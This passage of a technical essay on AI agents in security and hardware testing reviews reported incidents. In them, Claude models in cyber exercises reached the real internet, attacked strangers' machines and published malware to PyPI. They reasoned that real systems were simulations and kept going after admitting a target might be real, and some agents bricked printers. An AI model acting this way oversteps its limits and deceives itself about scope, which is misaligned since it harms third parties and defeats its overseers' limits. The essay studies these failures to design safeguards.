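| A banner on the system stating that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
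| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none, as one would expect if the model had already identified the company as real. Some requests continued despite the banner, but most of them only read public pages or other data.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made much the same error in January. It had accidentally cut off its own target by giving the target a network address that another machine was using. It recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to end the run seven more times.

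The model found a way onto the internet and mistook a stranger's machine for part of the exercise. It gained administrator access, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. In its written reasoning, the model never described the environment as simulated or questioned whether it had permission. Only about 1% of that reasoning mentioned that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party.

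Anthropic has studied this incident less closely and is less worried about it, mainly because the model tried to stop. That seems fair as a judgment of the model, but the model still had no permission to target a stranger's machine when the stop command failed. It could have waited, or kept reporting that it was stuck, until its budget ran out.

### A real website taken for a simulation

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another invented company. The model decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to open an account there, and took hundreds of actions trying to get one. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number.

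The software ran on 15 computers outside the exercise. Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Early in the run, the model noticed that PyPI's defenses against automated sign-ups looked real, and it reasoned that publishing on the real site would be an unacceptable attack. It then dismissed the concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The date was poor evidence that the site wasn't real, because models are used after their training data ends and should expect dates that seem too late.

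Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. After its actions in the incident itself, the model clearly said this about 1% of the time, described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and otherwise ignored the question. The model could therefore recognize the evidence but interpreted it differently during the run.

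Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that help justify what it is doing. The timing fits this description, because the model acknowledged possible real-world effects less often while it was collecting more evidence that the internet was real. Soon after committing to its plan, it acknowledged such effects in up to 88% of its answers to inserted questions. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

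The model's other failing was recklessness, Anthropic's term for a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Researchers added evidence that the system was real when the model was about to commit to its plan. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, the same as before.

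In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 2% or less. A 5% chance is too high for an attack that puts malicious software on a public site, where it can reach anyone who installs it. At 5%, the odds are 19 to 1 that the target is simulated, so the attack is worthwhile only if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times the benefit of continuing in a simulation. Here that benefit is small, because the agent would only be solving an exercise.

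Blunter messages did work. When researchers told the model that the host was live on the public internet, it never continued with its original way of publishing the package, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way instead. Researchers also tried a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its decision, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. A scope statement at the start of an hours-long run may therefore have little effect by the end.

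It is still unclear whether the model knew its target was real. Tools for interpreting its internal activity detected a sign that it did in 44 of the 234 actions where it called the environment simulated. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the result weak. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model knew it was reasoning dishonestly.

### A model that stopped once

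The third model in the July disclosure was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model went looking for the target and reached the internet. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was a sealed replica.

The agent scanned about 9,000 targets and assumed that machines near its own target were exercises for other competitors. It tried to access several and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

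Anthropic presented this in July as the behavior it most wanted to see. But when researchers restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It never did so when they replaced the real company name with an invented one. It always stopped when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the system was real.

The agent stopped in 5.5% of runs, but some of the other 94.5% might have stopped later. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the share of runs still under way after *n* blocks of ten actions would be 0.945ⁿ, and about half would still be attacking after 120 actions. But the chances may not be independent, because a model that has just argued itself into continuing may use the same argument next time. Anthropic doesn't know which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

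The research model's reasoning was also biased, but less severely than Mythos 5's. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from its testing period as signs of a real system, compared with 66% for a separate copy. Unlike Mythos 5, it acknowledged the bias when researchers pointed it out, conceding at least part of the criticism every time.

Researchers changed the instructions to tell the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, it then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Together with the failed stop command in the January incident, this suggests that some of the harm happened because the models had no way to quit.

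### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Exercises often include realistic details, so such details didn't prove that a target was real.

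By the end of August, Anthropic blamed the incidents on both its own security and the models' behavior (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, it withdrew the explanation it had given in July. The company had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Later experiments showed that separate copies of the models could recognize the same evidence as real, and that Mythos 5 often continued even after acknowledging that its target might be real.

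The July explanation was incomplete, but much of it holds. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed off from the internet. The false statement about internet access also gave the models a reason to doubt what they saw. Opus 4.7 is the clearest case against the original explanation, because it knew it was attacking a real company and never checked whether it was allowed to.

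Anthropic now wants every prompt for such tests to specify the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, and to state limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, unlike "You do not have internet access", which becomes false. Testers should also confirm that each exercise can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the exercise.

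Anthropic was investigating its own models, so an outside check would be valuable. It has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wide access to records and employees. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended, but METR appears to have published nothing about the four incidents by early December 2026. METR's other recent work on Anthropic doesn't provide that check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the Risk Report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

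### Newer models and other laboratories

Anthropic also gave the incident records to two newer models, just before the original model took a harmful step. These are the approximate shares of samples in which each model did not go ahead on the next turn:

| Decision | Model in the incident | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing the package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
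| The research model turns to machines near its target | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did consistently well, but Opus 5 did no better than the research model with the nearby machines. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, held back from those machines in about 85% of samples, so newer models aren't always more careful. The test covers only one turn and starts with another model's actions. In Anthropic's later simulated versions of the exercises, both newer models still sometimes caused serious harm.

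The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident after deliberately giving agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. If they do notice, their good behavior in tests is weak evidence of what they would do on a live bench.

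Anthropic began its search because OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board.

### The same errors on a bench

The lessons for hardware are inferences, because all of these incidents happened on computer networks and none of the published device cases tests whether an agent can tell two identical units apart.

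A serial port's name can change even if nobody moves a cable. If the computer numbers its ports in the order it detects the adapters, a restart could swap two of the numbers while the agent's notes still list sample B under its old one.

Reading an identifier from the device helps only if the identifier is unique to one unit. The number a chip returns over a debug interface may identify only the chip's type, which is the same for every lock of that model. A lock may also keep its serial number in the same flash memory as its firmware, so if the agent copies the whole memory of sample A onto sample B, both locks may report A's number.

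An emulator running the lock's own firmware can return the same startup messages as a real lock. Suppose a tester tells the agent that it is working on an emulator, and a colleague later connects a real lock to the same tools. The tester's statement is now false in the same way as Anthropic's statement about internet access. Agents shouldn't have to work out whether a lock is real before they can behave safely. If an agent keeps to the scope on emulators too, its mistakes about what is real will do much less harm.

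The models went looking for other targets after they ran into trouble with the assigned ones. Opus 4.7 had failed to get the flag from its target, the research model's target had shut down, and the early Opus 4.6 had disabled its own. This is particularly relevant to device testers because devices also go silent during tests, for example after a crash or a failed update. If a lock under test goes silent and the agent searches the network for it, the agent could easily find the lock on the office door instead.

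### Confirming which lock is connected

Suppose the agent has saved a copy of sample B's firmware and is about to install a new version over the serial cable. The computer has just restarted, so its ports may have new numbers. The agent needs to confirm that it is still connected to sample B.

It can't ask every lock on the network for its serial number, because the scope forbids even a request for information to the office-door lock. The cable offers a safer method:

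1. The tester follows the cable from the computer to the lock labeled B, which rules out the office door.
2. The tester switches that lock off and on while the agent listens on the port. The startup messages should appear as the power returns.
3. The agent compares the serial number in those messages with the number on the company's list.
4. If everything matches, the agent installs the firmware immediately. If anyone restarts the computer or moves a cable first, it repeats the check.

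The power test shows which physical lock is on the port, and the serial number shows whether that lock is in scope. The agent needs both, because someone may have put a label on the wrong lock or copied one lock's memory to another. It should check just before it writes, because the setup on the bench may change after an earlier check. Mythos 5's response to the scope reminder is another reason for the agent not to rely on what it read many turns earlier.

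| What the agent finds | Possible explanation | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages appear on cue with B's number | The port leads to sample B | Install the firmware |
| Messages appear on cue with A's or C's number | Wrong label, or memory copied from another sample | Stop and ask the company which lock this is |
| B's number appears, but at the wrong time | The port leads to another lock that reports B's number | Stop and have the tester trace the cable |
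| A number that belongs to none of the samples appears | Someone has connected a different lock | Stop and call the company's contact |
| Nothing appears | Sample B is broken, switched off or disconnected | Stop and report it, without searching the network |

Confirming which sample the cable leads to takes the tester a few minutes, which is reasonable before a firmware change but would be tiresome before every harmless read. The agent can read startup messages from any of the three samples, so for that it only needs to know that the cable leads to one of them.

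The target is harder to identify in radio tests because there is no cable to follow. The tester can switch off sample B while the agent listens, without transmitting, for the radio address that disappears. For tests over the office network, the company can remove most of the risk by moving the three samples to a separate network with no connection to the office-door lock.

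## Damage that cannot be undone

Tracing the cable and checking the serial number keep the agent from changing the wrong lock, but it can still ruin the intended one, as Claude did with the WAGO controller. The harm from such a mistake depends largely on whether anyone can repair the device.

An act is reversible if the agent can restore the earlier state with what it already has. It is recoverable if the repair needs more than that, such as special tools, skill, spare parts or another person's help. It is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with the means available.

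Those means differ from place to place, so the same act can belong to different classes:

| Act | Sample lock on the bench | Same model in a customer's door |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the lock | Reversible | Reversible, though someone may have to wait outside |
| A firmware write that fails halfway | Recoverable with a debug probe and a saved copy | Irreversible for the customer, who has neither |
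| Erasing the motor's calibration | Recoverable if someone saved the values | Irreversible unless the maker kept them |
| Setting a one-time fuse | Irreversible, though a technician may be able to replace the chip | Irreversible for the customer |
| Sending stored access codes to an outsider | Irreversible | Irreversible |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a finer scale for agents that use software tools, with five classes from no effect to irreversible. It sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone has saved the full earlier state, the agent can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A saved copy of the lock's firmware may meet only the first condition. If a failed write also disables the port the agent was using, the tester has to connect a probe, so the lock is recoverable but not reversible.

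Such classes are hard to apply, even for the people who invented them. Sufi reviewed the draft labels for a sample of real tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label and 67 were more cautious.

Undoing a change can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved file in their tests, they erased every change that someone else had made since it was saved. A tester who restores an old copy of a lock's memory could similarly delete an access code that an employee added after the copy was made.

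### How devices are permanently harmed

The chip maker Espressif warns in its manual for *espefuse*, a tool that sets one-time fuses, that users can permanently damage or "brick" a chip. Some groups of fuses accept only one write, because the chip stores error-checking data with the value. An agent that correctly writes one of two keys to such a group may therefore be unable to add the other.

Espressif's tool normally requires the user to type a word before each permanent write. This step makes a person pause, but an agent can type the word as easily as any other text. The tool's virtual mode is more useful to an agent because it lets the agent practise on a file instead of a chip.

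Changing the settings that protect firmware from being copied can erase a chip or lock it permanently. STM32F4 chips have one open level and two protected levels. According to STMicroelectronics' *How to change the readout protection on STM32F4*, going from the middle level back to the open one erases the flash memory. An agent trying to read the firmware might remove the protection first, which would erase the firmware.

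Nobody can undo the highest level of readout protection. It permanently disables the JTAG port, and even STMicroelectronics cannot analyse a faulty chip after this level is set. STMicroelectronics' *RDP* explains that on some of the company's other chips, a device maker can store unlocking keys in advance. Whether anyone can reopen a chip may therefore depend on what the device maker did long before the test.

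A tester can usually repair a bad firmware update while the bootloader still works, because the bootloader can accept another update. If the agent overwrites the bootloader too, the device may not start far enough to accept one. Some chips have permanent boot code that can still load new firmware. On others, the tester has to connect a debug probe or remove the memory chip and rewrite it.

Sometimes the normal repair depends on the part that has failed. In May 2023 an HP update disabled some customers' OfficeJet printers. The usual remedy was a factory reset through the touchscreen, but according to TechSpot's *HP firmware update that bricks printers still has no fix*, the touchscreen showed an error.

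Many devices also store values that the factory measured for each unit, such as sensor corrections. Espressif keeps some of these in fuses. If a maker keeps them in flash memory instead, erasing the whole chip deletes them, and a firmware file from the maker's website won't restore them because every unit has different values.

Flash memory also wears out. Makers often rate the flash in a microcontroller for about 10,000 erases per block. If an agent's faulty program erased and rewrote the same block every second, it would reach that number in under three hours. The device might work normally afterwards and fail months later, so a check at the end of the test could miss the damage.

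Many chips run at 3.3 volts, and a serial adapter set to 5 volts can destroy one as soon as the tester connects it. A small switch on the adapter often sets the voltage, and the agent can't see that switch.

### Accidents in industrial systems

Restoring a device does not undo what happened while it was in the wrong state. An agent that unlocks an office door by mistake can lock it again in a second, but that doesn't undo a theft that took place while the door was unlocked. The same is true of disclosed data. Waghmare and Sufi class a message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because restoring a backup can't make the recipients forget what they read.

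The consequences can be worse where a device controls machinery. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a short report from the US Sandia National Laboratories, describes three accidents during scans and security tests. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) repeats all three and cites Sandia, so it isn't separate evidence for them. It also describes accidents from maintenance and ordinary operation.

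| What people were doing | What happened | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a network that controlled nine-foot robot arms | An arm on standby swung round 180 degrees | None, because the person in the room was out of reach |
| Scanning a chip factory's network to list its equipment | A production control system froze | $50,000 worth of silicon wafers |
| Testing a gas utility's office network | The testers strayed into a connected part and locked up the control system | No gas through the pipelines for four hours |
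| Operating the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 2006 | Controllers stopped responding and two water pumps failed | Operators had to shut down a reactor by hand |
| Installing a security patch on the controls of a NASA oven | The oven stopped running, a fire started and no alarm went off for 3.5 hours | Spacecraft hardware |
| Updating one computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in 2008 | Its restart reset data, which safety systems misread as a lack of cooling water | A 48-hour emergency shutdown |

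Duggan doesn't date the three test accidents, name the sites or report how many similar tests went well, so the accidents can't be used to estimate how often a scan does damage. They also happened more than 20 years ago, but industrial equipment stays in service much longer than office computers, and an agent may well encounter a controller from that period.

The gas utility's accident began when testers hired to test its office network went outside that scope. The two scans are more troubling because nothing suggests that the people who ran them lacked permission or reached the wrong network.

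### An order not to change anything

Telling the agent not to change anything, as the engineer with five accessories did, may not prevent such accidents. The people who scanned the robot arms and the chip factory weren't trying to change anything. They used ping sweeps, which send a short message to each address to find out which ones respond.

Duggan explains that industrial controllers often have old processors and slow networks, which a scan can overwhelm. Their network software may also contain faults that never appear in ordinary use. Later tests of the failed Browns Ferry controllers showed that heavy network traffic made them crash. A request that is harmless to a sound device can therefore be dangerous to a fragile one, and the agent may not know which kind it is testing.

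Reading from a device on a bench can change it, even when the device has no fault. Some chips clear the record of an error once a program has read it. Opening a serial connection restarts some boards. A debugger often halts the processor before reading from it, which also stops the processor from controlling anything else. If this happens while a lock's motor is partway through moving, the door may stay open.

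Software tools can be misleading in the same way. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database query may begin like a read and still change something. During their review, a browser's search tool was recommended for the no-effect class because its option to save the results to a file was overlooked.

A better instruction lists the reads that the agent may perform and what has to keep working throughout. For live industrial networks, Duggan recommends methods that send no test traffic:

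- reading the lists of connected equipment that switches and routers already keep
- following the wires by hand
- listening to existing traffic
- scanning a duplicate or test system instead

An agent could do most of this if the operator gave it the files and a test system, but a person would have to trace the wires. Duggan also advises making sure the operators know about the test and, where manual control is possible, having someone present who can take over.

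### Two printer owners

In April 2026, Jake Walklate's 3D printer kept freezing at startup, and the maker's support team did not reply. *Thanks a lot Claude* (Walklate, 2026) describes how Walklate and Claude tried to repair it. They gained access to the printer's operating system and found that the program that runs the touchscreen was running out of memory.

Claude then suspected the network connection. It changed the startup sequence to turn off networking and added a script with an endless loop, which used all the processing time on the printer's single core. The touchscreen was already useless, and with networking off, Walklate could no longer log in to remove the script. Claude apologized for bricking the printer and had no solution.

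The printer could be recovered, but not with the means Claude and Walklate had at that point. Its chip has a recovery mode that accepts instructions over USB even when the installed software is broken. Members of an online community who modify these printers told Walklate about this mode and had already written tools for using it. Walklate used the tools to copy the printer's storage, repaired the files by hand and got the printer to start again. Judging by the printer's logs, this probably took less than a day.

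Claude's suspicion was also close to the truth. A slash in Walklate's street address was corrupting replies from the maker's server, and the printer overloaded itself with repeated requests. The printer worked once Walklate restored the firmware and turned networking off. Claude's idea was good, but it tested the idea badly, because the change that froze the printer also removed the way to repair it. If Claude had run the script once by hand instead of adding it to the startup sequence, restarting the printer would probably have cleared the problem.

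*I let AI fix my printer* (onlydole, 2026) describes a milder case. Claude got an office printer past an unnecessary toner warning in four minutes by changing one setting. It then tried to reset the toner counter as well, found several writable settings it didn't understand, and set them all to zero.

The settings controlled the network, so the printer restarted and lost its Wi-Fi connection. This happened again when Claude tried to restore the old values, and a third time while Claude said it was only reading. The owner couldn't tell whether the reads or the earlier writes had caused this. Each time, the owner had to enter the Wi-Fi password with arrow keys on a tiny screen. Claude then searched the web and found no known way to reset the counter remotely.

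These anecdotes can't show how often agents damage printers, because they are only what two owners chose to share. But in both cases, the agent cut the connection it was using to make repairs. Before an agent changes a device's network or startup settings, it should confirm that someone has another way to access the device.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers were working on this problem before language models could operate printers. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward, and its designers can easily omit something they care about from that reward. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a general remedy, relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The agent loses reward when it makes situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been.

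*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) extended the idea as attainable utility preservation. Its example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. The equipment stays broken even if the designers correct the reward. Broken equipment gets in the way of many goals, so a robot that protects its ability to achieve many goals will tend to leave the equipment intact, even if nobody has told it to.

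The designers give the agent a set of extra goals. Before each action, the agent compares the action with doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still achieve extra goal *i*. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

where the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ values after doing nothing, and a higher λ makes the agent more cautious.

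Suppose a lock-testing agent has three extra goals: reading the firmware, replacing it and opening the lock. Each has a value of 10 if the agent does nothing. Permanently disabling the debug port would reduce the values for reading and replacing firmware to 0, so the penalty is 20 and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the agent loses 0.67 × 20/30, or about 0.45. If disabling the port earns a reward of 1, the agent nets 0.55. It would prefer a harmless method that earns 0.8, but would disable the port if there were none.

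In small grid worlds, the method avoided several kinds of side effect with only five extra goals, even when those goals were random. Its simplest version failed a test of whether the agent would leave its own off switch alone, because the penalty didn't fully count delayed effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), the method avoided many side effects in more complicated simulations with a single random goal.

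*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes how agents can also learn which acts are irreversible from the order of events. A glass is always whole before it is shattered, but a bouncing ball can be high before or after it is low. If a model can predict with high confidence which of two situations came first, the agent treats the change between them as irreversible. Designers can then deduct reward for such changes or block them.

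Blocking irreversible actions is safer, but it can make a task impossible. Ferret estimates that about half the levels of the puzzle game Sokoban require at least one irreversible move. A device test may also require an irreversible step, so the lock company sets aside sample A for permanent writes that it approves.

Learning from the order of events may miss permanent damage to hardware. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, point out that an object on the floor beyond a robot's reach looks the same from one moment to the next, so the order of events gives no sign that it is lost. A lock that no longer works could also look the same as an idle one. According to *Learning to Undo* (2025), the method also estimates reversibility only over a short period and uses one threshold for every situation.

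In Shaik and Venkataraman's simulations, agents that had to learn without anyone resetting the environment got stuck more often as the traps grew, even when they used methods designed for safety. One agent that planned ahead learned to avoid the trap, but only after getting stuck during training. This is acceptable in a simulation, but a tester with three locks could ruin them all while learning this way.

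The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) decides when to request help by checking whether its current state seems irreversible. That is sensible for a robot that a person can pick up. But an agent making a permanent write to a chip has to ask first, because no one can undo the write afterwards.

Recent work applies these ideas to language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replaces the Q values, which are hard to compute, with scores from other models or simple checks. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks a tool call unless it can find a good enough sequence of steps to undo the call. The system scores the sequence by its weakest step, so a single irreversible step is enough to block the call, however useful the call is.

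In simulated customer-service work, this strictness raised average task scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and subject area, and the stronger models usually did worse with it. One model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the blocks may have been worthwhile. Still, the results are a good reason not to block every action that cannot be undone.

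### When a question is worth its cost

The agent can also ask a person before a risky act. Questions take up people's time, so a simple rule is to ask when

probability of damage × loss > cost of asking

Invented figures show how much the loss matters:

| | Sample lock | Industrial process |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of damage | 2% | 2% |
| Loss if it happens | $40 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss | $0.80 | $4,000 |
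| Cost of asking | $5 | $5 |
| Should the agent ask? | No | Yes |
| Probability above which it should ask | 12.5% | 0.0025% |

The last row is the cost of asking divided by the loss, which gives the risk above which asking is justified. For the industrial process, that risk is 1 in 40,000.

The rule assumes that asking would prevent the damage. If the person catches only one mistake in ten, a question about the process still saves $400 on average, far more than $5. But a question about a riskier act on a cheap device might no longer be worthwhile.

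Cautious rules can also produce many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack. The rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, and only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without one.

On the other hand, an agent that judges each act separately may ask too rarely. If every write to the sample has an independent 2% chance of destroying the lock, the chance that the lock survives 50 writes is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and the expected loss over all 50 is about $25. That justifies asking one $5 question about the whole series, even though the risk from any single write does not. The agent should therefore apply the rule to its plan as well as to each command.

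A serious objection to the rule is that the agent knows least about the probability. Claude didn't know what the office printer's settings controlled when it set them to zero, so any probability it gave would have been a guess. An agent that wants to continue may also lower its estimate, as Mythos 5 did when a researcher challenged it.

The agent doesn't always need a precise estimate of the risk. It can skip asking about the industrial process only if it is confident that the risk is below 1 in 40,000. It can rarely be that confident about a write it doesn't understand, so it should ask.

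For cheaper equipment, the tester can reduce the loss without knowing the probability. With a working backup, the tester may be able to restore a ruined sample in a few minutes, and a spare unit lets the test continue after a failure. *Revisable by Design* (2026) supports this approach by arguing that better tools, unlike a better model, can reduce the effort of undoing an act. A better model might still take fewer actions that need undoing.

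Waghmare and Sufi count an act as restorable from a backup only if the system confirmed the backup before the act. With a device, the tester should also restore the backup once, on a sample, to make sure it works. Even a working copy of the flash memory can't reset a fuse or repair a chip that the wrong voltage has destroyed.

The agent also needs a fixed list of acts it must not perform, whatever probability it estimates. For the lock test, the list could include everything the company's scope forbids and any act that could injure someone or send stored access codes outside the test.

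Nobody can list every dangerous act in advance, so the agent should also ask before it writes to a setting or an area of memory whose purpose it doesn't know. This rule might have saved the WAGO controller. Security research sometimes requires such writes, and the company can allow them on a sample it is prepared to lose. On the office printer, the rule would have stopped Claude after the first four minutes, when the warning had been dealt with and the Wi-Fi still worked.

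## Where limits can be enforced

A rule such as "ask before you write to memory you don't understand" protects a device only if something enforces it. A tester can set limits in the agent's instructions, in the harness or on the test bench, and some devices have built-in limits.

| Place | What it can stop | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Any act the model recognizes as forbidden, even one nobody listed | Acts the model misunderstands or talks itself into | A few sentences |
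| Harness | Commands that a check can read and match to a target | What a program does once it runs on the device | Setup, delays and wrongly blocked commands |
| Bench | Anything the wiring makes impossible | The difference between a permitted and a forbidden write to the same lock | Equipment and a person's time |
| Device | Debug access without the right certificate | What the tester does once access is open | Extra parts in the chip, and keys to manage |

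### Instructions

A clear instruction takes little effort to write and can change what an agent tries to do. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 routine tasks, such as deleting old files, with requests that left out part of the scope. Claude Code made changes outside the intended scope in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. The researchers then told each agent what it was allowed to change, for example only one user's files, and no agent attempted anything out of scope in 384 new runs.

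Nobody tried to mislead the agents in these tasks. On longer tasks, a model may stop following an instruction, as Mythos 5 did when it usually carried on despite a scope reminder three turns earlier. Other text the model reads can also influence whether it follows an instruction. For example, a lock's startup messages reach the model as text, and whoever wrote the firmware could put their own instructions in them.

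### How a gate works

A gate is a check outside the model that allows a command, blocks it or sends it to a person before it runs. In a device test, it would work like this:

1. **Parse the command.** The gate works out which act the agent has requested, for example replacing the firmware, and with which file.
2. **Resolve the target.** It translates a port name into a particular lock, preferably by reading the lock's serial number at that moment.
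3. **Look up the scope.** It checks whether the company permits this act on this lock, at this time and under these conditions.
4. **Decide.** It runs the command, blocks it and gives the agent the reason, or asks a person. If it couldn't parse the command or resolve the target, it should not run the command.

Parsing is difficult when the agent has an ordinary command line, because one line can start a script that does almost anything. It is much easier when the agent has only a few narrow tools, as in LoopHIL. But even a good parser can't predict everything a program will do on the device, and the write that destroyed the WAGO controller came from such a program.

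The gate has to resolve a port name to the device it refers to, because the name alone doesn't show whether that device is in scope. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with job numbers when they asked AI models to check commands that cancelled a computing job by its number. Even with the scope stated, the models approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they saw only the commands. The rate fell to 4% when the models also saw earlier results, which could show whose job it was.

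The agent must not be able to edit the scope that the gate uses. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a signed grant that a session can narrow but never widen. Before relying on such a gate, the tester would send it commands it should refuse, such as one with an expired grant or a disguised address.

ROE Gate's *Your AI Pentest Agent Has No Rules. Until Now* advertises a product that applies fixed rules first and passes unclear cases to a separate AI model. According to its maker, each approval works once and expires after 30 seconds. On a test bench, that would leave little time for someone to move a cable between the check and the write to the device. The maker also claims the agent can't manipulate the separate model, because that model receives only the policy and the proposed action. This claim is too strong, since the action can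 contain misleading text. The maker cites other people's research on risky agents but gives no test results for its own product.

Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026) describes a gate that the company uses in its own tests. The system checks every action against the scope, then classifies each proposed test of a running system as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous. A person must approve destructive and ambiguous tests, and for now a tester approves the non-destructive ones too. Rapid7 doesn't report how often the classification is right. With hardware, many tests could be ambiguous, because even a read can be dangerous on some devices.

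The gate should check whether an action is in scope before it assesses risk, because a small or reversible effect is a poor reason to let an agent change someone else's device. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium-risk. It approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible.

### Letting another model judge

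Rules can't settle every case, so some gates ask a second AI model to judge the command. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works in security tests, using 30 tasks in which the most direct route to the goal went outside the stated scope. Five professional penetration testers labeled all 4,897 commands from 100 runs, and by majority vote 7.7% were scope violations. Eight AI models then judged the same commands with different amounts of context.

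These are the results for three set-ups, converted to 1,000 commands, of which 77 are violations:

| Judge and what it sees | Commands flagged | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, general policy only | 1 | 0 | 77 | 1 | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2, with the user's request and earlier commands | 133 | 67 | 10 | 66 | $3.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with the user's request | 188 | 73 | 4 | 115 | $4.20 |

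With only the general policy, seven of the eight judges caught almost nothing. Caldwell and colleagues' conclusion that no fixed policy can enforce scope goes further than their evidence. Their policy named no targets, because the scope was in the user's request. They didn't test rules written for one engagement, such as the lock company's list of serial numbers and permitted acts.

When GLM-5.2 judged with the full record of the run, it was only slightly more accurate and cost nearly twice as much. Opus 4.8 caught fewer violations with the full record than with the request alone. The full record also includes text from the system under test, which an attacker could use to mislead the judge.

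This is difficult partly because scope itself can be unclear. The five professionals disagreed about 12% of the commands. They averaged 0.78 against one another's majority view on a score that combines missed violations and false alarms, while the best judge scored 0.66.

Most of the tasks involved websites, nobody tried to deceive the judges, and the models date from June 2026, so these numbers are only a rough guide to a device test today. Still, a judge that catches 94% of violations isn't safe enough for permanent writes. If an agent requested ten forbidden fuse writes and the judge's errors were independent, the chance of catching all ten would be 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. A simple rule that blocks every fuse write would catch all ten if it could recognize them.

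### Approvals that people stop reading

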